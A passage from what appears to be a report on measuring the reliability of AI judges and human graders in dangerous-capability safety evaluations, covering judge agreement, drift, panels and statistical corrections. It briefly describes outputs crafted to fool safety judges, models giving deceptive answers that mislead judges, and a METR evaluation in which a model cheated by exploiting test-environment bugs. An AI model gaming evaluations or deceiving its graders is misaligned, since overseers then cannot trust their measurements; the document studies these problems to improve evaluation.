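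The results also come from models and judges well behind the current frontier. The largest of the four models has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the judges are specialised classifiers from 2024. The researchers left out commercial models partly because companies often suspend accounts that submit harmful requests. The audit is therefore strong evidence against relying on these four judges to sort flagged responses, but weaker evidence about how well a current frontier model with a detailed rubric would judge them.

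### RAND's biology graders

RAND has reported much better results with judges that apply experts' rubrics. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a judge to score 11 AI models on biology questions and on instructions for common laboratory techniques. They report that in preliminary investigations the judge reached "parity with human experts" when both used the same rubrics, but say that conclusions about its effectiveness need a more rigorous study.

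Dev and colleagues tested judges on that project's material, using the same 48 AI answers that their non-experts had graded. The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, missed the three biologists' average by 12% of the scale (95% interval 8.6% to 16.3%), or 1.2 points on a ten-point question. After the team adjusted for differences between graders, the judge's advantage over the non-experts was 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

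A judge that matches a research assistant with a checklist may not match a biologist. To find out, the team would have to measure how far each biologist's scores fell from the average of the other two, then compare the judge's scores with the same averages. An error of 12% could be smaller or larger than the disagreement among the biologists. The 48 answers also came from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. Spotting what is missing from a weak answer is probably easier than finding the one serious mistake in a fluent answer from a current model.

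Dev and colleagues mainly wanted to know how to prompt a judge. The table gives GPT-4.1's error with three kinds of prompt: the experts' rubric as written, a version that an AI model rewrote to be clearer and more structured, and a version that a program called DSPy tuned on practice examples. The last column gives another grader's error with the rubric as written.

| Material | Plain rubric | Rewritten rubric | Tuned prompt | Comparison grader |
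|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.159 (non-experts) |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.187 (non-experts) |
| AI agents' biology tasks | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.188 | 0.129 (GPT-4.1 nano) |
| HarmBench responses | 0.098 | 0.436 | 0.469 | 0.346 (Prometheus) |

The plain rubric was best or nearly best everywhere. With it, GPT-4.1 also did far better on HarmBench responses than Prometheus, an older model trained specially for grading. These results are much more favourable to judges on HarmBench than those of the coin-flip audit, but the RAND team used an existing set of labelled responses, and no other judge had first removed the ones it considered safe.

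The other two prompts show that changing the prompt can make an accurate judge inaccurate. On the HarmBench responses, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.469 when the team switched to the tuned prompt. A grader who gave every response the midpoint of the scale could not have an error above 0.5. Tuning did little harm to the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, whose error on the same responses was 0.116, so the team could not have predicted GPT-4.1's increase from the smaller model's results. They suspect that the tuning overfitted to the practice examples, which an AI model had written. Evaluators need to validate a judge again after trying to improve its prompt.

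Judges also agreed on wrong answers when scoring the agents' biology tasks. With the tuned prompt, four models had the same error, 0.188, and the statistics comparing each of them with the GPT-4.1 nano baseline are identical to four decimal places. Most likely, all four gave the same scores to all 70 transcripts, and they may even have given every transcript the same score. If so, any statistic that counts matching verdicts would have shown perfect agreement among them, even though their error was five times that of GPT-4.1 with the plain rubric.

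Weaker models judged more accurately when they were asked about one checklist point at a time and their yes answers were added up. On the biology answers, this cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1's error rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.144, which could easily be chance.

GPT-4.1's error of 0.038 on the agents' tasks is the most encouraging of RAND's figures for safety testing, where evaluators increasingly have to grade long records of what an agent did. That is less than a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 6. But the scale measured how far the agent got with its task, which a reader can mostly see in the record. Whether advice would help a novice is harder to judge from the text. Also, only one biologist scored each record, so the judge was matching one person's opinion.

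Dev and colleagues think that errors this low may be close to the limit of what their datasets can detect, because some expert labels are wrong and some questions are ambiguous. The same limit applies to any validation against human labels, since a judge that was better than the experts would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

### Agreement of 90%, twice

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked their judge on 500 responses in *SARSteer*, a paper on making models that take spoken requests safer. They drew the responses from five models, with and without their safety method, and added some from attacks. People labelled each response without knowing the judge's verdict or which model had produced it.

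| | Judge says safe | Judge says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People say safe | 271 | 43 |
| People say unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge and the human raters agreed on 90.8% of responses, with a kappa of 0.81. Nearly all of the judge's errors were false alarms, 43 in total. In each one, the model being judged had clearly refused and then written something harmless on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous or what a legal alternative would be, so the judge seems to have reacted to the topic.

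About 81% of this judge's flags were right, compared with 22% of StrongREJECT's in the coin-flip audit. Both the judges and the models differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the judges. Differences in sampling probably explain much of the gap. Lin and colleagues took responses from across their experiments, while the audit labelled only flagged responses, many from methods that produce a great many attempts.

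Lin and colleagues conclude that their published attack success rates are upper bounds because the judge overestimates risk. That is reasonable for their mix of responses, but the judge may not overestimate risk for other models, because its false alarms came from the tested models' habit of explaining their refusals. If a future model refused without explanation, most of those false alarms would disappear and missed cases would make up a larger share of the errors.

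A second check seems even more favourable. In *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026), three experts rated 100 responses from the tested models for safety and for practicality, meaning whether someone could apply them. A model-based judge matched the experts' majority verdict on 90% of the responses for safety and 94% for practicality, while pairs of experts agreed on 82% and 77%. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the judge can reliably stand in for expert evaluation.

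The two percentages measure different things. Each expert was compared with another individual, while the judge was compared with a majority vote, in which some individual quirks cancel out. When three experts split 2–1, two of the three pairs disagree, which lowers the experts' agreement score, but a judge that sides with the majority is counted as agreeing fully.

The experts' pairwise agreement has to be converted into agreement with the majority before it can be compared with the judge's score. If pairs of experts agreed 82% of the time on safety, all three must have agreed on 73 of the 100 responses and split 2–1 on the other 27 (73 + 27/3 = 82). Two of the three experts are in the majority on each split response, so the average expert matched the majority on 73 + 27 × 2/3 = 91 responses, compared with 90 for the judge. For practicality, the same calculation gives 89 for the average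 expert, compared with 94 for the judge.

That comparison is slightly unfair to the judge, because each expert's own vote helped decide the majority. The cleanest test is how often the judge matched an individual expert, on average. Golchin and Wetter do not report this rate, but their figures put it between 81% and 88% for safety. It would be 81% if all ten of the judge's misses were on responses where the experts were unanimous, and 88% if all ten were on responses where they split.

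| | Safety | Practicality |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts match each other | 82% | 77% |
| Average expert matches the majority | 91% | 89% |
| Judge matches the majority | 90% | 94% |
| Judge matches one expert (possible range) | 81–88% | 83–87% |

The judge matched an expert about as well as another expert did on safety, and somewhat better on practicality. This is still a good result, but the judge's advantage is smaller than the gap between 90% and 82% suggests. The sample was also only 100 responses, so the 95% interval for the judge's 90% runs from 83% to 95%.

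Golchin and Wetter reported percent agreement instead of kappa because most of the responses fell into one class. Without knowing the size of that class, a reader cannot tell how much of the 90% agreement a judge could reach by always choosing it.

In specialised subjects, experts have sometimes agreed with each other more often than a model-based judge agreed with them. Szymanski and colleagues found a gap of 11 or 12 percentage points among dietitians and psychologists. The judges they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but agreement on general safety questions does not establish agreement on technical ones.

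### Style, tone and newer judges

A judge can also change its verdict when the dangerous content stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* found that changing only the style of the outputs raised the share of harmful outputs that a judge passed as safe by up to 24 percentage points. When the researchers altered outputs to deceive the judges, some judges passed every harmful output as safe. The researchers warn that a low attack success rate can create a false sense of security.

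The judge that Lin and colleagues tested made the opposite kind of error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also reviews related work that found errors in both directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that an apology at the start of a response could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. Other researchers found that judges rely more on malicious-sounding language than on real harmful knowledge, and that many supposed successes were invented or useless instructions. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found models whose deceptive answers sounded harmful and fooled the judges.

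A judge swayed by tone could overstate or understate the danger in a weapons evaluation. It might flag a confident answer full of mistakes as dangerous and pass a correct one that reads like a textbook. A checklist of technical points, like the one RAND's judges used, leaves less room for tone to matter because the judge has to find each point in the text. However, an answer that contains every point and one fatal error can still score well.

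Stronger models should be better at finding such errors, and RAND's figures give some support for this. GPT-4.1's error was less than half of Claude 3.5 Haiku's on the biology answers, and less than a third of its own smallest version's on the agents' tasks. A strong judge may still share the mistakes of the model it grades. If both models learned from the same web pages that bakers at altitude should use a cooler oven, the judge will approve the error in the bread answer. This is a greater concern for developers who use one of their own models to grade another. Dev and colleagues also list AI judges' preference for their own outputs as a known bias.

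For cyberattacks, evaluators need a judge mainly for questions they cannot answer by running the code, such as how close a failed attempt came to working or whether written advice would help an attacker. HarmBench includes both cybercrime requests and chemical and biological requests. The audit found that the judges' accuracy varied by subject, so a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on either type of request.

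Published validation lags behind the models that developers could now use as judges. Dev and colleagues tested five models, the newest being GPT-4.1, and left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models cost more and take longer. Many also do not let the user set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the same judge with the same prompt can score the same output differently from one run to the next.

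## Do the same graders give the same verdict later?

Graders sometimes disagree with their own earlier verdicts. If an expert rereads 100 outputs and changes ten verdicts, a colleague who has the same standards and is equally inconsistent would also differ from the first reading on about ten. Some of the disagreement between graders may therefore come from each grader's own inconsistency.

Random inconsistency produces errors in both directions, so it partly cancels out when an evaluator counts flags over many outputs. Grader drift is a change over time in how a grader applies the same criteria, and it often shifts verdicts in one direction. If graders become stricter between March and September, a model tested in September will look more dangerous than one tested in March, even if their outputs are equally harmful.

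### Why people change their verdicts

The usual check is a test-retest study, in which graders score some of the same items again after a gap. This adds cost, and according to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), the extra work can also make graders careless, distracted or, when tired, more lenient about their own standards.

The order of the outputs can also affect the verdicts. An answer with half the steps may look dangerous after ten refusals and harmless after ten complete sets of instructions. Giving each grader a different random order keeps this effect from distorting the scores of the same outputs every time, but it does not make any individual score more accurate.

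Graders also change their criteria as they see more outputs. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, which presents EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automated checks for AI outputs. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, which makes it hard to write a complete rubric in advance.

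Someone grading the bread answers might start by checking only that the steps are in order. After seeing several answers with no oven temperature, she begins to reject any that lack one. Her earlier verdicts used an easier standard, and she may not notice unless she goes back to them. The later standard is probably better, but the change makes her scores inconsistent.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of how people learn to recognise techniques of social influence, annotators labelled the same texts before and after the main task. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how much they changed. To tell whether the annotators had learned something or become tired, researchers would also need separate evidence about which labels were right.

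In a study of news topics, *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a human annotator relabelled a set of texts without seeing the earlier labels. Krippendorff's alpha between the two attempts was about 0.80 for the annotator and 0.93 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels, then repeat the exercise months later. The segments began and ended in much the same places, but labels changed in every myth. The order of the labels stayed much the same, but the points where one label changed to the next shifted by one step. AI models put these points in the same places on repeated runs. Shvets therefore suggests that a "human" annotation with suspiciously stable labels may have come from a model, which could help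 researchers catch crowd workers who use chatbots.

If danger judgments behave similarly, an expert might reliably pick out the passages that matter in an answer but change their mind about how serious those passages are. Results from one reader of Sumerian myths are weak evidence for this. Forensic researchers have retested fingerprint examiners, but published retest figures for experts who grade weapons advice are hard to find.

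A change in the panel can look like drift. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell to 39% in the third round of labelling, when a new annotator joined. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The average was 40% for all three annotators and 27% for the returning pair, so anyone who looked only at the panel's average could have concluded that the material had become more stigmatising.

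### The same judge, run twice

A model-based judge that grades each output in a fresh prompt does not get tired or remember the previous output, but its verdicts still vary. Evaluators usually try to prevent this by fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical material to test whether this works. In two of the benchmarks, the judges chose the better of two answers, and in a third they scored single answers from 1 to 10.

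| Judge | Chance that two runs disagree, Arena-Hard | Chance that two runs disagree, AlpacaEval 2 | Average score, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Run not completed | 7.64 |

On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of comparisons. In the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. In danger grading, the outputs with unstable verdicts are probably those closest to the cut-off.

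Ayyagari suspects that verdicts changed because of tiny rounding differences when a cloud provider processes many requests together, but did not isolate the cause. All four judges ran on Google's cloud platform, so verdicts may change more or less often on other providers' services. The true rates of change could also be higher, because the platform may occasionally have returned a stored result instead of running the judge again.

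*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a much higher average flip rate of 13.6%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Yagubyan measured the share of runs that differed from the most common verdict, while Ayyagari measured the chance that two runs differed. If 13.6% of runs on one comparison gave the less common of two verdicts, two runs would disagree about 23.5% of the time. Yagubyan also used a temperature of 1 and 29 pairs of answers chosen to be close. The median flip rates for the two judges were only 4% and 6%, so a few very unstable pairs account for much of the average.

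In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), general-purpose judges changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their safety verdicts when researchers resubmitted unchanged cases, while the most stable purpose-built systems changed 0% to 1%.

Variation of this size has little effect on some totals. In Ayyagari's study, no model's overall win or loss against the baseline changed between runs, even with the least stable judge. Averaging similarly steadies estimates of the share of requests that a model fulfils, but it doesn't help when a claim rests on the single worst output. If a judge flags an output in 10% of runs, an evaluator who runs the judge ten times and counts any flag will flag that output 65% of the time.

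A better use of repeated runs is to take a majority vote. Yagubyan found that 11 runs were enough, on average, to reproduce the majority verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. But a stable verdict can still be wrong. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had a small judge, Qwen3 1.7B, repeatedly choose between answers in a test where the right choice was known. A majority of five votes was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. The gain was small because the judge made nearly the same mistakes in every vote.

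A judge can also be highly repeatable while responding to something irrelevant. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest alpha of 0.98 on the JudgeBench benchmark, but swapping the order of the two answers changed 37% of its verdicts. The same swap changed only 2% of verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the same alpha.

### New versions and new wording

Providers may update or retire a model without notice, so *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends revalidating judges at regular intervals. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. Once a judge is unavailable, nobody can test whether it would give the same verdicts again. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using a downloadable model and keeping a copy.

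The effect of an update is hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that all five updates it examined changed how severely the judge marked, some making it harsher and others more lenient. The researchers had expected severity to change, but they had also expected agreement to stay about the same. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, rose by 0.03 to 0.06 when Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 with Sonnet 4.6. In Ayyagari's table, Sonnet 4.6 also scored the same MT-Bench answers 0.7 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 had.

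An update can also make a judge nearly useless for ranking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared two successive versions of Mistral Small on the same proposals. The newer version gave 93% of them one identical score, and 59% of the older version's top 30% dropped out of the new top 30%. Choosing the new top 30% at random would have replaced 70% of the old one on average, so little of the old ranking remained.

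Yang and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy between successive releases of another judge, MiniMax M2. Individual verdicts could still have changed, because accuracy stays the same if an update corrects ten verdicts and spoils ten others. Their judges also mostly chose between two answers, which would not reveal a general increase in severity. An evaluator who flags every score of 4 or more would notice such an increase immediately.

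Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of a grading prompt with a single judge. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the six tested models, the average range was 13.4 percentage points among all 12 prompts and 10.8 points among prompts that differed only in surface wording. Minor rewording of a judge's instructions between two evaluations can therefore look like a change in the tested model.

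### When the coding rule changes

Verdicts can also change because someone has replaced the rule, as happened with a disputed count from a 2025 laboratory trial. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. About half of the novices could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into steps and records how far each participant got. One step in a task on assembling DNA was "Requested the correct materials". Of the 60 participants in the AI group who requested any materials, Active Site coded 56 as correct.

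In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND checked the participants' requests and laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several DNA fragments, only some of which were right. The team recoded each person by the fragments they had used in their last attempt, and found that 33 had used the right ones (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

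| | Used the right fragments | Used the wrong fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Requested the right fragments | 33 | 23 |
| Did not request them | 0 | 4 |

The two codings agree on 37 of 60 participants (62%), and kappa is only 0.16. This doesn't show that either team graded badly, because they weren't applying the same rubric. A participant who ordered five fragments and then used the wrong two had still requested the correct materials, so both codings can be accurate. Either team might also reproduce its own figures perfectly on a second attempt.

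The choice of rule affects any figure based on the count. Four of the 33 had used an unsuitable assembly method, leaving 29 with a workable combination. Twelve participants completed the task, which is 21% of the original 56 but 41% of the 29.

The SecureBio and RAND rule is better for finding out who had a chance of success, since nobody can assemble the right product from the wrong fragments. But it counts only the last attempt, so someone who used the right fragments early on, failed for another reason and then switched to the wrong ones counts as wrong. The team also chose the rule after the trial's results were public, when researchers can more easily settle on one that supports their explanation. Active Site changed a rule too, lowering the success threshold for a different task to a fifth of its original level after the trial ended. It did so before learning which participants had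 had AI help, which makes it much harder to favour one group, even unintentionally.

To separate grader drift from the effect of a new rule, an evaluator needs to have the old records regraded under the old rule. If the count stays at 56, the graders have not drifted and the whole difference comes from the new rule. Regrading only under the new rule would mix the two effects.

### How evaluators can catch drift

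Drift is easiest to find by having the judge regrade a fixed set of reference outputs before each new batch. If the scores on the reference set change, the judge has changed. If only the scores on new outputs change, the tested model is the more likely cause. *Who Drifted* (2026) presents a method for making this distinction. The researchers tested it by deliberately introducing drift, either by switching to a smaller judge or by telling the same judge to choose the lower score whenever it was undecided between two scores.

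A control chart, a tool from factory inspection, helps decide how much change between gradings is too much. It plots the same measurement at regular intervals, and any value more than three standard deviations from the usual level is investigated. Suppose a judge regrades the same 100 outputs every week and normally flags about 20, and any two runs disagree on 4.5 of the 100 verdicts on average. If the verdicts on different outputs vary independently, the variance of the number of flags is half of 4.5, or 2.25, so the standard deviation is 1.5. The limits are therefore 20 plus or minus 4.5, and a count from 16 to 24 needs no investigation.

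| Week | Flags | Newly flagged since week 1 | No longer flagged | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 21 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 19 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 21 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| 5 | 29 | 14 | 5 | 19 |

In week 5 the count is far outside the limits, so the judge has become stricter. In week 4 the count looks normal, but 17 verdicts changed, when four or five is usual. The provider may have replaced the model with one that is about as strict but flags different outputs. An evaluator should therefore track individual verdicts as well as the total.

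The limits have to be calculated from repeated runs on the same outputs. The standard formula for a fresh random sample of 100 gives a standard deviation of 4 and limits of 8 to 32, so the judge in week 5 would pass. Small drifts are hard to catch even with the right limits. If the judge began to flag two more outputs in every 100, the reference set would need about 500 outputs for the expected increase to reach the three-standard-deviation limit.

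A reference set also becomes less useful with age. A judge may grade the old outputs consistently while its verdicts drift on a newer model's longer or more technical answers. If the reference outputs end up in a judge's training data, its scores on them may stay stable while its other scores change. Evaluators can prevent some of this drift by fixing the judge's version in the grading protocol, but only until the provider retires that version.

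Experts don't have time to regrade hundreds of outputs every week, but evaluators can hide a few repeats among the new material. If an expert grades 40 outputs a day and four are repeats, ten days produce 40 pairs of verdicts. If 36 of those pairs match, repeatability is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 77% to 96%. Experts may recognise a striking output and remember their earlier verdict, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

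The direction of the changes helps separate drift from random inconsistency, but a few repeats provide little evidence. If all four changed verdicts went from safe to dangerous, the expert might be getting stricter. But if each change was equally likely to go either way, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight. That probability falls below 5% only with six or more changes.

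## How much can grading error change a threshold result?

Suppose a developer's policy treats a model as having crossed a red line if more than 2% of its answers on a test are dangerous. The model gives 10,000 answers, and 100 of them (1%) really are dangerous, so it is below the line. A grader who catches 90% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would produce these verdicts:

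| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 5.85% of the answers, almost three times the limit, but only 90 of the 585 flags (15%) are correct. Every model would breach the policy with this grader, because even one that never gave a dangerous answer would score about 5%.

The grader's sensitivity, the share of dangerous outputs it catches, is 90% here, and its specificity, the share of harmless outputs it passes, is 95%. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a rare disease is. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 1% of a population has a disease, but a test with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity is positive for 1.9%.

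Grading error does not always inflate the count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw share of flags is too high when the true share is below

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

and too low when it is above. For the grader in the table the turning point is 0.05 / 0.15, or one third, so the raw figure will overstate any rare danger. A more lenient grader who catches only 60% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 has a turning point of about 0.25%. That grader would report 0.7% for the same model, which is too low.

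### Correcting the count

If the grader's error rates are known, the true share is easy to recover. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the 5% flag rate expected on a wholly harmless model, leaving 0.85%. The denominator is the 90% chance of a flag on a dangerous answer minus the 5% chance on a harmless one, or 0.85. Dividing gives the correct answer, 1%.

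In practice, evaluators have to estimate the error rates by comparing the grader's verdicts with experts' labels on a sample. Suppose the sample includes 100 harmless answers, of which the grader is expected to wrongly flag five. If it happened to flag three, the corrected share would be 3.3%, which is over the red line. If it flagged seven, the corrected share would be −1.4%, which is impossible. About half of such samples would give three or fewer false alarms, or seven or more.

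The next table uses the interval formula that Lee and colleagues recommend. It assumes that the evaluators also checked 50 dangerous answers and that the grader flagged 45 of them.

| Harmless answers checked | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0 to 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0 to 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.3 to 1.8% |

Only the last row puts the model clearly below a 2% limit, and it needs as many expert labels as there are answers in the test, so the experts could grade the whole test instead. The number of dangerous answers checked hardly matters here, because dangerous answers are so rare that a grader who misses a few more of them barely changes the total. The variance formula implies that evaluators should check about 72 harmless answers for every dangerous one.

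Grading more of the model's answers does not help much either. Cai and colleagues reanalysed a study from April 2020 in which 50 of 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, tested positive for Covid antibodies. The first estimate of the test's specificity used 371 samples known to be negative, three of which had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 0.85%, with an interval from 0 to 2.06%, so all 50 positives could have been false. After the study team had assembled 3,324 negative samples, the estimate for the same volunteers was 1.24%, with an interval from 0.68% to 1.87%.

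When specificity is estimated from a very small sample, a single verdict can decide the result. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The specificity estimate came from 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that person had tested negative, it would have been 5.7%, and if one more had tested positive, it would have been below zero. Model-based judges have the same problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a check of AI product recommendations, specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

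Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when the flagged share is lower than the judge's false-alarm rate. This is reasonable if readers understand that zero means "too few to distinguish from false alarms" and not "none". The paper also resamples the error rates along with the data, so its intervals include the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Simpler intervals can be too narrow. In simulations by Cai and colleagues with a specificity of 99.6%, measured on 371 samples, one standard type of 95% interval contained the true prevalence only 89% of the time.

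### When the reference labels are in doubt

The correction treats the experts' labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues say so, and assume that the humans either agree or have settled their differences. Experts often disagree about weapons advice, so this is a large assumption. Suppose another expert rereads the 100 answers labeled harmless and decides that two of the five the grader flagged were dangerous after all. The false alarms fall to three in 98, and the corrected share rises from 1% to 3.2%. The two changed labels turn a pass into a breach, although the grader's verdicts on the 10,000 answers are the same.

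Evaluators also cannot safely measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them on the next. If the new model writes longer or more technical answers, the judge might wrongly flag 7% of the harmless ones instead of 5%. If 1% of the new model's answers are actually dangerous, correcting with the old error rates would give an estimate of 3.3%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences of this kind when two judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the denominator of the correction (sensitivity + specificity − 1) was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. In one case, applying a judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models produced a confident finding that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends checking the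 denominator for each model before trusting a corrected figure, and treating every estimate with more caution when the denominator is small.

### What a panel adds

A panel can remove many false alarms before anyone needs to correct for them. Suppose three graders, each with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, read the same 10,000 answers. The fourth column of the table assumes that their errors are independent. The last column assumes that about 50 answers, a tenth of each grader's false alarms, mislead all three, perhaps because they sound technical.

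| Flags needed | Dangerous answers caught, of 100 | Harmless answers flagged, of 9,900 | Precision, independent errors | Precision, some false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader working alone | 90 | 495 | 15% | 15% |
| Any one of three | 99.9 | 1,412 | 7% | 7% |
| Two of three | 97 | 72 | 58% | 47% |
| All three | 73 | 1 | 98% | 59% |

If the graders' errors are independent, majority voting catches more of the dangerous answers than a single grader and raises far fewer false alarms. Requiring unanimity gives almost perfect precision but misses 27% of the dangerous answers. If the graders share all their errors, all three flag the same 585 answers and every rule has 15% precision. Even when only a tenth of the false alarms are common to all three, the precision of unanimity drops from 98% to 59%.

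Requiring three independent graders to agree is not reliable enough for every red line. If a single dangerous answer counts as a breach, a harmless model that gives 10,000 answers would fail 71% of the time, because the graders would unanimously flag an average of 1.25 answers by mistake.

The audit of safety judges described earlier found them nearly unanimous and mostly wrong on some requests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such overlap costs, using nine AI models that judged how one statement relates to another. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

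k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could bring the total above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong.

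*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 in another set of ten judges, which made them worth 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Neither paper tested danger judgments, where the correlation could be higher or lower, but a developer who assumes it is zero will overrate a unanimous panel.

### The rule for combining scores

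Panels that give numbers instead of flags also need a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change the result. In the Amazon-led study of weapons planning, technical experts put the chance that a biological plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6% on average, and operational experts put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues had set the threshold at 4% and compared it with the lower average, so the model did not meet it. The model would have met the threshold if they had used either the higher average or the mean of the two, 11.1%.

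Taking the lower average is much like requiring a unanimous vote, because a measure counts as exceeded only if both panels put it above the threshold. Taking the higher average is like acting on any one flag, since one panel is enough. In biology there is a good case for the lower average, which came from the technical experts. They know more about whether the science would work, and their estimate was closer to the record of past plots. But a developer more worried about missing a real danger than about a false alarm would choose the higher average. The mean gives both panels equal weight, which is hard to justify if one of them is judging outside its field.

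The choice of panel made no difference on the study's other six measures, where both panels were on the same side of the threshold. It would not have changed the overall verdict on biology either, because Gupta and colleagues required a model to exceed all their criteria. The biological plans also failed the main test of whether the model improved them materially, and fell short on the chance of delivering the weapon, where even the operational experts' 25% was just under the 26% threshold.

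The 4% threshold was itself a judgment. The team based it on past plots. Four of the 89 biological plots had caused ten or more casualties, although the study's scenarios aimed at 100 or more. For chemical plans, the team counted past plots with at least 100 casualties. The same rule in biology would have given a threshold of zero, because no biological plot had caused that many, and every estimate would have exceeded it.

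### When the scoring rule moves the result twentyfold

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the result depended mainly on how cheating was scored (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task does not allow. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up.

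| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Two graders who agreed perfectly on which runs were cheating could therefore report results that differ by a factor of more than 20. It is reasonable to count those runs as failures, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, or as successes, because finding a way round the test can itself take skill. Discarding the runs avoids that choice, but it left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why that interval is so wide.

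METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. If the threshold had been a fixed number such as 40 hours, whether the model crossed it would have depended on how cheating was treated.

### Why scores near the cut-off flip

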